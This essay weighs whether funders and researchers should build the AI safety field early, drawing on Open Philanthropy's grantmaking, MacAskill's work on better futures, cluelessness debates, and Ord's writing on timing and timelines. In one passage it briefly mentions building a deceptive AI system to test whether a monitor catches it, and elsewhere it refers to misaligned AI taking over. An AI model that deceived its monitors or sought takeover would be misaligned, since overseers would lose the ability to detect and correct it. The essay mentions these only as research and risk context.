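Even a developer with a perfect test for alignment would be only one of many, and governments and donors would still have to decide what to push for. Open Philanthropy began funding AI governance work in about 2015, but for years it could not find enough good grants to spend as quickly as it wanted. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this work, attributed much of the difficulty to a shortage of intermediate goals, meaning changes in law, policy or practice that would clearly raise the chance of a good long-term result.

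A funder that is confident in a goal can pay any competent group to pursue it, whatever the group's own reasons. Without that confidence, it has to rely on people who share its aims and can use their own judgement. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the skills and interests for governance work. Paying other researchers to find better goals was also difficult, because it was hard to define projects that would answer a longtermist's question when the researcher had a different one in mind.

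Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about more basic matters, such as whether slower AI progress lowers existential risk. Slower progress would leave more time for safety research. But Shah and colleagues point out that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by others may accomplish little, and a rule that bound only careful developers might even put careless ones ahead. Two people could agree entirely about the danger and still disagree about such a rule. Muehlhauser thought strategic agreement had been easier to reach in work on pandemics, where the targets of outbreak control are more familiar.

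Open Philanthropy did endorse a few goals. It supported particular lines of alignment research, and efforts to make people aware of how hard it is to be sure that complex AI systems are safe and secure. Many of its other grants paid for research into which goals to pursue, or for scholarships, career advice and training. Premise 2 leads to field-building because a funder that doesn't know which policy to back can still support people who may be able to tell later. The uncertainty remains, though, since those people could also back the wrong policy.

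The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The main limit is now staff time. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more because transformative AI may arrive sooner than it expected and because it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations, not because it has found its missing goals. The totals are also for technical work, security and field-building, whereas Muehlhauser's doubts were mostly about policy.

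There are signs that the question is still open in governance. Coefficient Giving closed a call for governance proposals in January 2026. In a notice preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, it says it expects its governance grants to keep growing but is moving staff from the call to looking for critical gaps itself. The call covered "strategic analysis" as well as policy and law, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*, and a separate team is working out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient Giving has become much more willing to act, but it is doing so before the strategic question is settled.

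### What to aim for after survival

Suppose both efforts succeed, and humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without extinction or takeover. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, an essay series published by Forethought, that most of what is at stake would still be undecided.

He separates the chance of surviving from the value of the future if we survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the future would then be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach, figures close to his own views. The expected value of the future is 80% of 10%, or 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times larger. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

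MacAskill thinks that improving a future in which we survive is probably harder than making survival more likely, and he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. The comparison also depends on the 10% figure, which is a much stranger claim than it looks because he defines a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is 10% as good as the best if having it for certain would be only as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Most people would not think of a happy and peaceful world that way.

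MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, admit that this is not intuitively obvious. They ask the reader to picture a "common-sense utopia" in which there are a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little suffering among animals or machines. They claim that even this world might lack most of its possible value because of a flaw its inhabitants haven't noticed.

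One example is how to treat digital beings. If the future contains vast numbers of conscious AI systems and people own them like any other software, those systems may be much worse off than they could have been. If they have full voting rights instead, they will soon outnumber human voters and control how society runs, and anyone who thinks that human values matter in particular may regard that as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. Theories of wellbeing could also disagree more than they do now. Today, someone who thinks only experience matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship mostly agree on how to help people, because health and money make life better on either view. But a civilisation that could design minds from scratch might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends, which the first person would consider a triumph and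 the second a disaster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several such factors, so that a low score on any one makes the whole product low. In their simplest model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that value, 0.24.

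The model's results depend on its assumptions. If the five factors all rose and fell together, because wise societies tend to get everything right and foolish ones everything wrong, about 13% of futures would reach half of the top value. The model also picks its numbers at random, so it leaves out any effort to do well. MacAskill and Moorhouse intend this, to show how rare good futures are when nobody aims for them.

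Optimists reply that people often hit small targets. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common. The optimists' case has two parts, convergence and bargaining.

Those who expect convergence can point out that people with very different outlooks already value health, prosperity and freedom, and that attitudes to slavery and women have improved over the past few centuries. Advanced AI could clear up the factual mistakes behind many moral disputes. It could also make people so rich that they have everything they want for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. Some readers of early drafts of the essays thought even a world dictator would probably work out what was good and bring it about.

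MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if there is an objective moral truth, it may well strike most people as alien, and people could learn it without wanting to act on it. If there is none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing on the details, which matter when the target is narrow. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that wealth will make people generous. They estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn annually at a 5% return.

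Groups can bargain even if they disagree about what is good. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a very good future. But it works badly between groups that want the same resources for different purposes, and it invites threats. One group could extort another by threatening to create whatever the other most hates. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats would make the future as a whole worse than nothing.

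In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. The optimists' arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to around 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. The case for trade is more convincing than the case for convergence because it requires less of people. But trade requires power to be spread widely enough that people with the right views have some of it, and it requires a way to prevent threats. Neither is guaranteed, and some believers in convergence would be satisfied with a dictator, which would leave nobody to trade with.

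People also don't have to describe the best future to work towards it. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions carefully and keeps its options open. This turns part of the question about ends back into the strategic question of which laws and institutions would get us there.

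### If everyone agrees that extinction is bad

An obvious objection is that preventing human extinction is a clear goal, since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible.

The objection is strongest on the technical question. A developer can test today whether a system could help someone build a weapon, without needing a theory of the good life, though it remains unclear how much the results prove. A shared fear of extinction helps less with strategy. Everyone can agree on what would count as failure and still not know whether a given law makes it more or less likely, and AI governance has no equivalent of an emissions target to measure progress by.

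About ends, the agreement settles very little. It does not even cover all the catastrophes that longtermists want to prevent. If people lived on in comfort while AI systems made every important decision, some would call it a disaster and others a success, and nobody can classify such a world without some view of what the future is for. Nor does it say how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of a better future. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options:

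| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If a near-best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the dystopia −1, then someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.8 scores the cautious option at 0.77 and the ambitious one at 0.6. Someone who values it at 0.0001, because it leaves almost all of the universe unused, scores the cautious option at 0.05 and the ambitious one still at 0.6. The two would make opposite choices, even though both regard extinction as an enormous loss.

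Someone who aims only to prevent extinction can reasonably leave such disputes to later generations, and for that person premise 2 covers only the technical and strategic questions. Waiting is risky because some decisions may come early and be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that space settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives very rapid industrial growth, and that whoever goes first may claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available.

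The three questions also need different people. Technical work needs machine-learning researchers, and also computer security specialists, because part of Google DeepMind's plan is to treat an AI system as an untrusted insider. For strategic work, Muehlhauser advised people to first get experience inside a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Questions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of distant galaxies are for philosophers, lawyers and economists. Evidence that one question is open is therefore a poor reason to hire people for another. For example, MacAskill's uncertainty about the good society does not show that the world needs more alignment engineers. Work on which outcomes to aim for currently gets little of the money. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is starting a fund for AI safety and governance, and expects "flourishing futures"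 and digital sentience to make up only a small minority of the fund's grants (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

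## Whether research can be expected to make the goal clearer

An open question is a reason to fund research only if research would help answer it. Premise 3 is that it would. Research has answered many questions before, but this does not establish the premise, because somebody could eventually check the answers to most of them. Nobody alive today can check whether a grant made this year will improve the next million years.

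### The meta-option

Greaves and MacAskill propose a "meta-option" as a fallback for anyone who doubts that today's long-term projects do more good than bednets. The option is to fund research into which projects to support, since it may find one that does more good. The benefit comes from making later spending more effective.

The idea predates their paper. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarises Paul Christiano's 2013–14 argument for treating the comparison of causes as the best cause. Some causes do orders of magnitude more good than others, and nobody should yet be confident about which ones, so even a modest improvement in the ranking is worth a lot.

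The meta-option is useful only if research changes beliefs enough to change a decision and somebody with money or power acts on the new beliefs. Greaves and MacAskill state the second condition explicitly and assume the first for the sake of argument. They think the burden of proof lies with the critic, who would have to show both that every option open to society has a negligible effect on the far future and that no better option will ever turn up or could be found by searching.

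That standard is hard to meet for a critic who says that nothing works, but it doesn't hinder one who says we can't tell whether our actions help or harm.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

A donor is choosing between two strategies, such as campaigning for a law that slows AI down and helping the most careful developers to stay ahead. She thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. If she spends her whole budget on the right strategy, she cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If she spends it on the wrong one, she raises the risk by 0.5. Guessing therefore gains her, on average,

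½ × 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points

Alternatively, she could spend a fifth of the budget on a study that identifies the right strategy 80% of the time, and put the rest into whichever strategy it favours. If effects are proportional to spending, she gains

0.8 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.56 percentage points

So the study more than doubles what she achieves, although it leaves her less to spend. The table changes one assumption at a time.

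| Assumptions | Guess now | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| As above: the study is right 80% of the time | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| The study is right 60% of the time | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| The study is right 54% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The study is no better than a coin toss | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| There is only a 10% chance that anyone heeds the study | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The wrong strategy raises the risk by 1.5 points | −0.25 | 0.40 |
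| The donor is already 90% sure of one strategy | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The study is worth funding only if its accuracy is at least about 54%. There must also be some chance that whoever controls the remaining money will follow the result, but if the study is 80% accurate, a 14% chance is enough. If other donors with budgets of the same size would also have guessed without the study, each one who follows it gains 0.45 points at no extra cost. Most of the value of the meta-option could come from these other donors.

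The sixth row is the case Greaves and MacAskill describe. Acting now does more harm than good on average, so the donor would do better to buy bednets, but the study is still well worth its cost. In the last row the study is worthless, because even after a result against her favourite she would be about 69% confident in that favourite and would carry on as before.

Some evidence suggests that both conditions can hold. Objections and further analysis changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future would be if humanity survives. Coefficient Giving says it is spending more partly because it now expects transformative AI sooner, so at least one large funder acts when its beliefs change. Governments are harder to persuade. Muehlhauser also found it difficult even to commission research that answered a longtermist's question.

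The 80% figure is the hardest to defend. A weather forecaster can measure her accuracy by comparing her forecasts with the weather that follows, but nobody has a comparable record for studies of AI strategy. The debate about cluelessness is partly about whether anyone is entitled to assume an accuracy of even 54%.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is lacking a sufficient basis to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with a version she thinks is harmless. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You delay her, yourself and then other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive. Those children and their descendants will do things that matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects do not fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. If each is as likely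 to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. The chance that helping her turns out better overall than walking on is roughly 50%.

We can still make decisions based on expected value when we can't predict their distant effects. For every way that helping an old lady cross the road could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking on could. We should give the two the same probability, so they cancel out, and we can decide based on the benefit of her crossing safely. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

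Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons of quite different kinds on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bednets, which she and MacAskill later used as their benchmark. Saving a child's life changes the size of the population, directly and through the child's descendants, and lower child mortality also affects how many children people have. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and the effect may be bigger than the benefit to the child. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health care weakens the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments don't cancel out, because none of them has an equally plausible counterpart on the other side.

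AI safety research might produce the methods that prevent a catastrophe, or it might make AI more useful and so lead people to build dangerous systems sooner.

Greaves suggests that a person in this position may need a set of probabilities instead of a single one. An action might be best according to some of them and worst according to others, and it could then be indeterminate whether she may take it. This differs from a tie, such as the one faced by Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. The ass could reasonably pick either pile, and an extra handful on one would settle the choice, but it wouldn't settle the choice for someone who has no idea how the two piles compare.

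Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* makes a similar point about decisions in one's own interest, and holds that probabilities should always be single numbers. On that view, the donor should act on her best estimate, however uncomfortable she feels.

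In their joint paper, Greaves and MacAskill argue that funding AI safety is unlike helping the old lady, because the money might have its intended effect. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than making things worse. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI safety saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are more confident that a reasonable single best estimate would not be that low. Both are judgements about the evidence that someone who feels clueless is unlikely to share.

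### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The objection is harder to answer if no one has thought of the considerations that matter most, a problem philosophers call unawareness. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. By today's standards, he could have done the most good by hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, but he would not have thought of that. He might instead have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence.

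They give three reasons for not abandoning expected value:

- Every model leaves out detail. Missing a relevant detail is like missing any other piece of information, and a choice can still be rational given what the person knew.
- A model can include a catch-all possibility, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", with its own probability and value.
- The best option may be one that nobody has thought of, but their argument needs only a minimum for how much good the known options can do.

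Anthony DiGiovanni answered them in 2025 in a series of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In 2026 the forum opened a competition for critiques of his argument and arranged for him to take questions from prospective entrants, as *AMA* announced.

DiGiovanni argues that unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how a die will land can still list the six possible results, but someone considering whether "misaligned AI takes over" has no list of the enormous number of futures that label covers, some far worse than others. The catch-all for possibilities she hasn't thought of is vaguer still, and she has to give it some value. Setting that value to zero, on the grounds that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, is a strong assumption. People have some reasons to expect that the considerations they have missed mostly count against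 a given project, and other reasons to expect the opposite, with no sign that the two exactly balance. DiGiovanni concludes that the estimate for almost any project should be a wide range that spans zero.

One of his examples shows how a project that mostly works as intended can still do net harm. Suppose it moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future under rogue AI to one under benevolent people but, as a side effect, moves 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent people. The project does net harm if the loss in value from rogue AI to malevolent people is more than ten times the gain from rogue AI to benevolent people. Someone with only a vague picture of all three futures can't easily rule that out. The same difficulty affects Greaves and MacAskill's third reply, since any minimum they set has to allow for effects that nobody has foreseen.

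The unawareness argument starts from the idea that you can prefer one action to another for the good it does overall only if you in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) objects that you can reach this better-informed judge's verdict indirectly, much as a patient can trust a drug that she couldn't evaluate herself. *My soft critique of the unawareness argument, in a nutshell* (2026) objects that it is unclear how coarse a person's understanding must be before she can't trust her best guess, and argues that she could still justifiably favour an action in at least some contrived cases.

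Neither criticism does much on its own to defend attempts to improve the long-run future. The patient can rely on drug trials, but nobody has trial results for the long-run effects of AI policy, and real grants are not contrived cases. The second criticism does show, however, that DiGiovanni needs a way to say where the line falls. Without one, it is hard to be sure that all attempts to improve the future are on the wrong side of it.

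### Whether research escapes the objection

If the trouble is that people know too little, research seems the natural remedy, and the two-strategy example shows how it could help. Suppose the donor can say only that the first strategy has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being right. Its expected gain could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.55 points. The same is true of the second strategy, so she can't rank them. The study still has an expected gain of 0.56 points, because it identifies the right strategy four times out of five, whichever one that is. That is more than either strategy gains at any probability she considers reasonable. So there can be a clear case for research even when she is clueless about how to act.

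This works only if the donor knows how accurate the study is. If she knows only that its accuracy is between 45% and 85%, the gain is between 0.14 and 0.62 points, and at the low end she would do better to guess. Accuracy could fall below 50% if the researchers share a blind spot and all make the same mistake. Both strategies might also be harmful for a reason that neither the donor nor the researchers have considered, in which case a study of which one is "right" would only help her choose between two harmful strategies.

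DiGiovanni extends his argument to research. He grants that research could help people later find better projects or carry them out more effectively, but thinks its side effects are just as hard to weigh as those of other work. Someone who spends months studying a project may keep thinking about it and attempt something worse than she would have otherwise. He discusses building a movement separately from quiet study whose results go only to selected people. A movement draws attention to its subject and tries to gain influence, so it has more ways to backfire. The case for early AI safety work particularly needs to answer this concern, because it recommends building a whole field.

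The medieval example gives some support to both sides. A donor who funded open-ended inquiry instead of conversion would have backed what turned out to matter, without foreseeing any of its benefits. But a donor who wanted to fund research might well have chosen theology, and a good study of how to save souls would only have made him better at spreading the faith. Research clarifies the goal most reliably when researchers are already asking roughly the right question.

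In AI, premise 3 is well supported for many technical questions, plausible for parts of strategy, and mostly a matter of faith for philosophical questions about what future to aim for. A team testing whether a monitor catches deceptive behaviour can build a system that deceives, run the monitor and count the failures. The team learns how accurate the monitor was on those cases, though the result may not hold for more capable systems. Researchers on strategy get slower and less direct feedback. They can find out within a few years whether a law changed what companies do, but not whether it made catastrophe less likely. Philosophers studying what future to aim for have only argument to rely on. MacAskill's revised estimate shows that argument can change a careful person's mind, but nobody can check whether the new number is closer to the truth.

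DiGiovanni could reply that even an excellent monitor might prove harmful over millions of years. The same is true of bednets and of doing nothing, and he does not claim that some other cause is better. He concludes that total good across all time gives no reason to choose one option over another, so people have to rely on other values, such as honesty or care for those they love. A donor who accepts this could still fund AI safety for the sake of people now alive if she thinks the risk is high enough. DiGiovanni has doubts about that move too, since he sees no principled way to separate the effects that should count from those to set aside.

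### Saving the money instead

A donor who doesn't know what to do could also keep her money until she does. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a longtermist fund, which would pay out whenever an action appeared that would do enough good for the far future. They note that shares, housing and similar investments returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015, though they expect substantially lower returns in future. The main danger is that a later government would misuse the money, but even a 90% chance of this within a century is a risk of only about 2% a year.

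Some funds have lasted a long time. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, with three quarters of the money to be released after a century. By 1990, the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. Texas founded its Permanent School Fund in 1854, and if such funds failed at a rate of 2% a year, it would have had only a one-in-thirty chance of surviving until now. Greaves and MacAskill take this as a sign that 2% is too pessimistic. Long-lived funds are easier to remember than failed ones, but Greaves and MacAskill say they know of no large number of government funds that were meant to last and collapsed.

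Investment growth alone is a slow substitute for knowledge. Money that earns 7% and has a 2% annual chance of being lost grows by about 4.9% a year on average. In the two-strategy example, a donor who saves her budget and then guesses would have to wait about 17 years to match the 0.56 points she would get from the study today, and the choice between the strategies would have to stay open that long. If the chance that AI closes off that choice is more than about 4.6% a year, saving and then guessing is worse than guessing now.

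The case for saving is stronger when the donor can learn more without paying for it. Suppose that in five years she will be able to identify the right strategy with 80% accuracy from other people's work or the behaviour of newer AI systems. By then her budget will have grown by about 27% on average, and she won't have spent a fifth of it on a study. If there is a 10% chance that the decision comes before then, waiting gains her about 0.80 points, well above the 0.56 from a study today. If the chance is 50%, waiting gains her only 0.44. The two options are equal at about 37%. The free evidence also has to be good, because at 60% accuracy the study today would be better even if she were certain to have the five years.

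Saving is better than studying when the deadline is probably far off and useful evidence will arrive anyway. It is also better when a study today would be little more reliable than a guess. That may be the case while the threat is too distant for anyone to see what would help, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Studying is better when the deadline may be close or when nobody else will produce the evidence. AI safety looked more like a case for saving in 2014 than it does now, because timelines were longer. Formal models of spending compare the two options year by year.

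Saving does not avoid cluelessness either. DiGiovanni points out that other donors might copy the saver and withhold money from an urgent project. A comment in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* adds that a fund that keeps growing probably becomes a more tempting target for groups with military and political power. A fund that pays out only when a good enough opportunity appears also needs people who can recognise one. Unless others train those people, the savers will have to pay for some research themselves.

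## Which kinds of work are worth more when done early

People can save money until someone knows how to use it, but they can't save working time, so those who want to contribute their labour must decide now how to use it. According to premise 4, research on AI safety must start well before anyone needs its results. Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour supports this only in part. It describes five ways in which the value of work on existential risk depends on its timing. Nearsightedness favours waiting. Course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early, though mostly on work other than research into the risk itself.

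### The case for waiting

Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might then become clear that another risk mattered more, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she could have achieved more by working on policy. In any of these cases, she would have done better to wait until she could see the problem more clearly. Ord faults her for leaving so much to luck, though not for lacking foresight.

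Her case illustrates nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what will help against a distant threat. If nothing else changed over time, an hour of work on existential risk would be worth more the later someone did it.

### Four reasons to start early

Course setting means finding out that a large effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. Effective altruists might, for example, be training specialists in one risk when they should be training people who could work on any of several. The sooner somebody notices, the fewer years of training go to waste. Ord counted writing his essay as course setting.

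Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in ability that takes little effort to keep up. Someone who plans to get a degree should do it early in her career, because she will have more years to use it. The same applies to gaining political influence and to making an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. If someone invests an hour's wages at a few per cent a year, the money will buy about two hours of work in two or three decades. Recruiting people can yield much more, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose sight of its core values or fall apart.

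Serial depth is the number of stages that must be done one after another. A builder can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many workers he hires. If AI safety depends on a long series of discoveries, each building on the last, then adding many researchers late may not make up for lost time.

Ord gives a Cold War example of the value of long thought in an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see them. The idea was useful only once governments had accepted the principle of destroying weapons they had already built. Ord says that people come up with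 such ideas after thinking about a problem for a long time, whereas some people have thought for less than a day about how to verify an AI treaty and concluded that it is probably impossible.

Serial depth is especially important for premise 4 because it is the only one of the four reasons that directly supports doing the research itself early. Ord was also least sure of this reason. The examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most, which is weak support for starting decades ahead.

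### Build first, research later

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, and equally plausible that work on growth, such as recruiting, or on finding a better direction would produce ten times as much value. If both figures compare early work with later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. The figures show roughly how much he thought timing could matter and do not come from data.

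He therefore recommended building capacity early and leaving most direct work for later. Money, political influence and committed supporters are less exposed to nearsightedness, because people can still use them if a different risk turns out to be the important one. He wanted more course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, then a greater focus on research into specific risks in the decades after that. He suggested that career advice might change in the same order, from movement building, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

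Ord's essay supports the conclusion of the five-premise argument, that people should build the field now, better than it supports premise 4. People who cite the essay in favour of an early start can easily miss this difference. A donor who followed it in 2014 would have paid for recruitment and training, and for only a little research on how to make AI safe.

Ord did accept some early research, for three purposes. It might show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. It might give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who would then do far more work on it than the founders could. And it might help with fundraising and keep a movement together, since people are unlikely to stay with one that remains abstract for years. In each case the research matters more for its effect on later work than for its results.

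When the essay was cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project to the EA Forum, a commenter there thought these exceptions deserved more weight. The commenter argued that a movement has to form around something, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research. If you only talk about doing it, "you attract people who like to talk about research." Concrete work also teaches things that planning cannot, much as philosophy students learn more from reading Plato than from reading about him. And a very good AI researcher should probably do AI research even if recruiting is more valuable on average, because she may be bad at recruiting.

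The commenter's argument makes it harder to separate direct work from field-building. A doctoral student's first paper on AI safety might contain nothing that anyone will use in twenty years, but writing it trains her to do the later work. Ord's "less than a tenth" is a fair discount on the paper's findings, but it excludes the value of her training. A young field probably needs more direct work than his essay suggests, and it should choose projects partly for what they teach the people who do them.

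### Committing too early

Researchers who start before they can see what the technology will be like may mislead their successors as well as waste their own time. People who have spent years on an idea tend to defend it, so a plan they devise too early could become the standard one even if it is wrong. This is a particular worry for laws and institutions. AI that proved useful mainly for teaching would need very different rules from AI that proved useful mainly in war, and anyone writing the rules beforehand would have to guess how it would be used.

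An apparent counterexample is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Scientists there agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. According to MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), people sometimes cite the conference as a case where scientists identified a new technology's dangers in advance and acted on them. If they are right, it might show that early action doesn't have to become dogma.

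The history supports this in one respect. In 1974 a group of scientists published a letter calling for a temporary ban on two kinds of experiment. One kind added genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying loops of DNA, and the other combined such DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The scientists changed their position within about a year, when the Asilomar conference, as *Trust in Science* recounts, refined the ban and partly lifted it. If anything, commercial pressure later made the new rules too weak. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene.

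The specific rules from Asilomar turned out to be easy to revise, but the scientists' assumptions about safety were much harder to change. Half a century later, researchers met again to reconsider the questions raised there. Yi, one of the organisers of that later meeting, writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the mindset of 1975 equated safety with keeping engineered organisms physically contained. That makes sense for a laboratory, but not for a genetically modified crop, which farmers grow in open fields. Yi also reports a common criticism that the 1975 participants treated risk as a technical matter and left out wider ethical and social questions.

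Asilomar is also a poor test of work done decades ahead, because the technology was already arriving. Yi traces the alarm to the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her summer course, insisted that the work stop, and she dropped it. That summer, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes, her supervisor Paul Berg lectured on related work in Sicily, and about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards. The first results came out in 1972. By 1973, another of Berg's students, working with collaborators, had cloned animal genes in bacteria. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that scientists had already made impressive progress, although the techniques had no practical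 application yet.

The conference therefore took place after the key experiments but before the products. MIRI, summarising a report by Katja Grace, describes the dangers that prompted the conference as relatively immediate but says they turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The conference seems to have improved general laboratory safety practices. It may also have prevented regulation, which was a benefit only if the research was better left unregulated.

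Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that looked somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar. Asilomar suggests that researchers can avoid premature commitment when they have experiments to learn from. AI safety researchers had few relevant systems to experiment on in 2014 but have many now, so the worry is less serious for technical work. It remains serious for ideas that nobody can test, such as which institutions should control advanced AI.

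### When nobody knows the deadline

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) returns to the question of what to do first. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 10% chance on either side. He gave the same median in the July interview with Wiblin.

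Ord gives such a wide range because well-informed experts disagree so much that it would be overconfident to side firmly with any of them, and because the experts themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon. He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a one-in-ten chance that it comes after 2050.

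These dates change the balance between the five effects, weakening growth the most. Suppose an hour of recruiting brings in one hour of other people's work, and this amount then grows at a steady rate until transformative AI arrives. The table shows how many hours there would be by then. The growth rates are illustrative, though Ord's 2014 essay expected double-digit growth in the early years of a movement.

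| Wait for transformative AI | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (the short end of Ord's 2014 range) | 11 hours | 95 hours |
| 12 years (his 2026 median) | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| 3 years (the short end of his 2026 range) | 1.3 hours | 1.7 hours |

Even the top row is generous, because Ord expected growth to slow once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to delay direct research, since a threat that may be three or twelve years away is easier to see than one 25 years away. For both reasons, direct research now compares better with recruitment than it did in 2014. Ord's original timetable also supports moving toward direct research, because the decade he set aside mainly for building capacity ended in 2024.

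Ord now gives another reason for direct work. AI safety and governance probably get less attention today than they will in future, so an extra researcher can do more good now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a project will finish too late. His advice has changed considerably since 2014, when he expected most direct research to be worth more later.

### Why long projects can still be worthwhile

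Ord argues that people shouldn't limit themselves to work that can have an impact within a year or two, and takes writing a book as his example. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and let readers absorb it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case and keep its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk. A five-year project is therefore the better choice if, without the risk, it would be worth over 25% more than a quick one.

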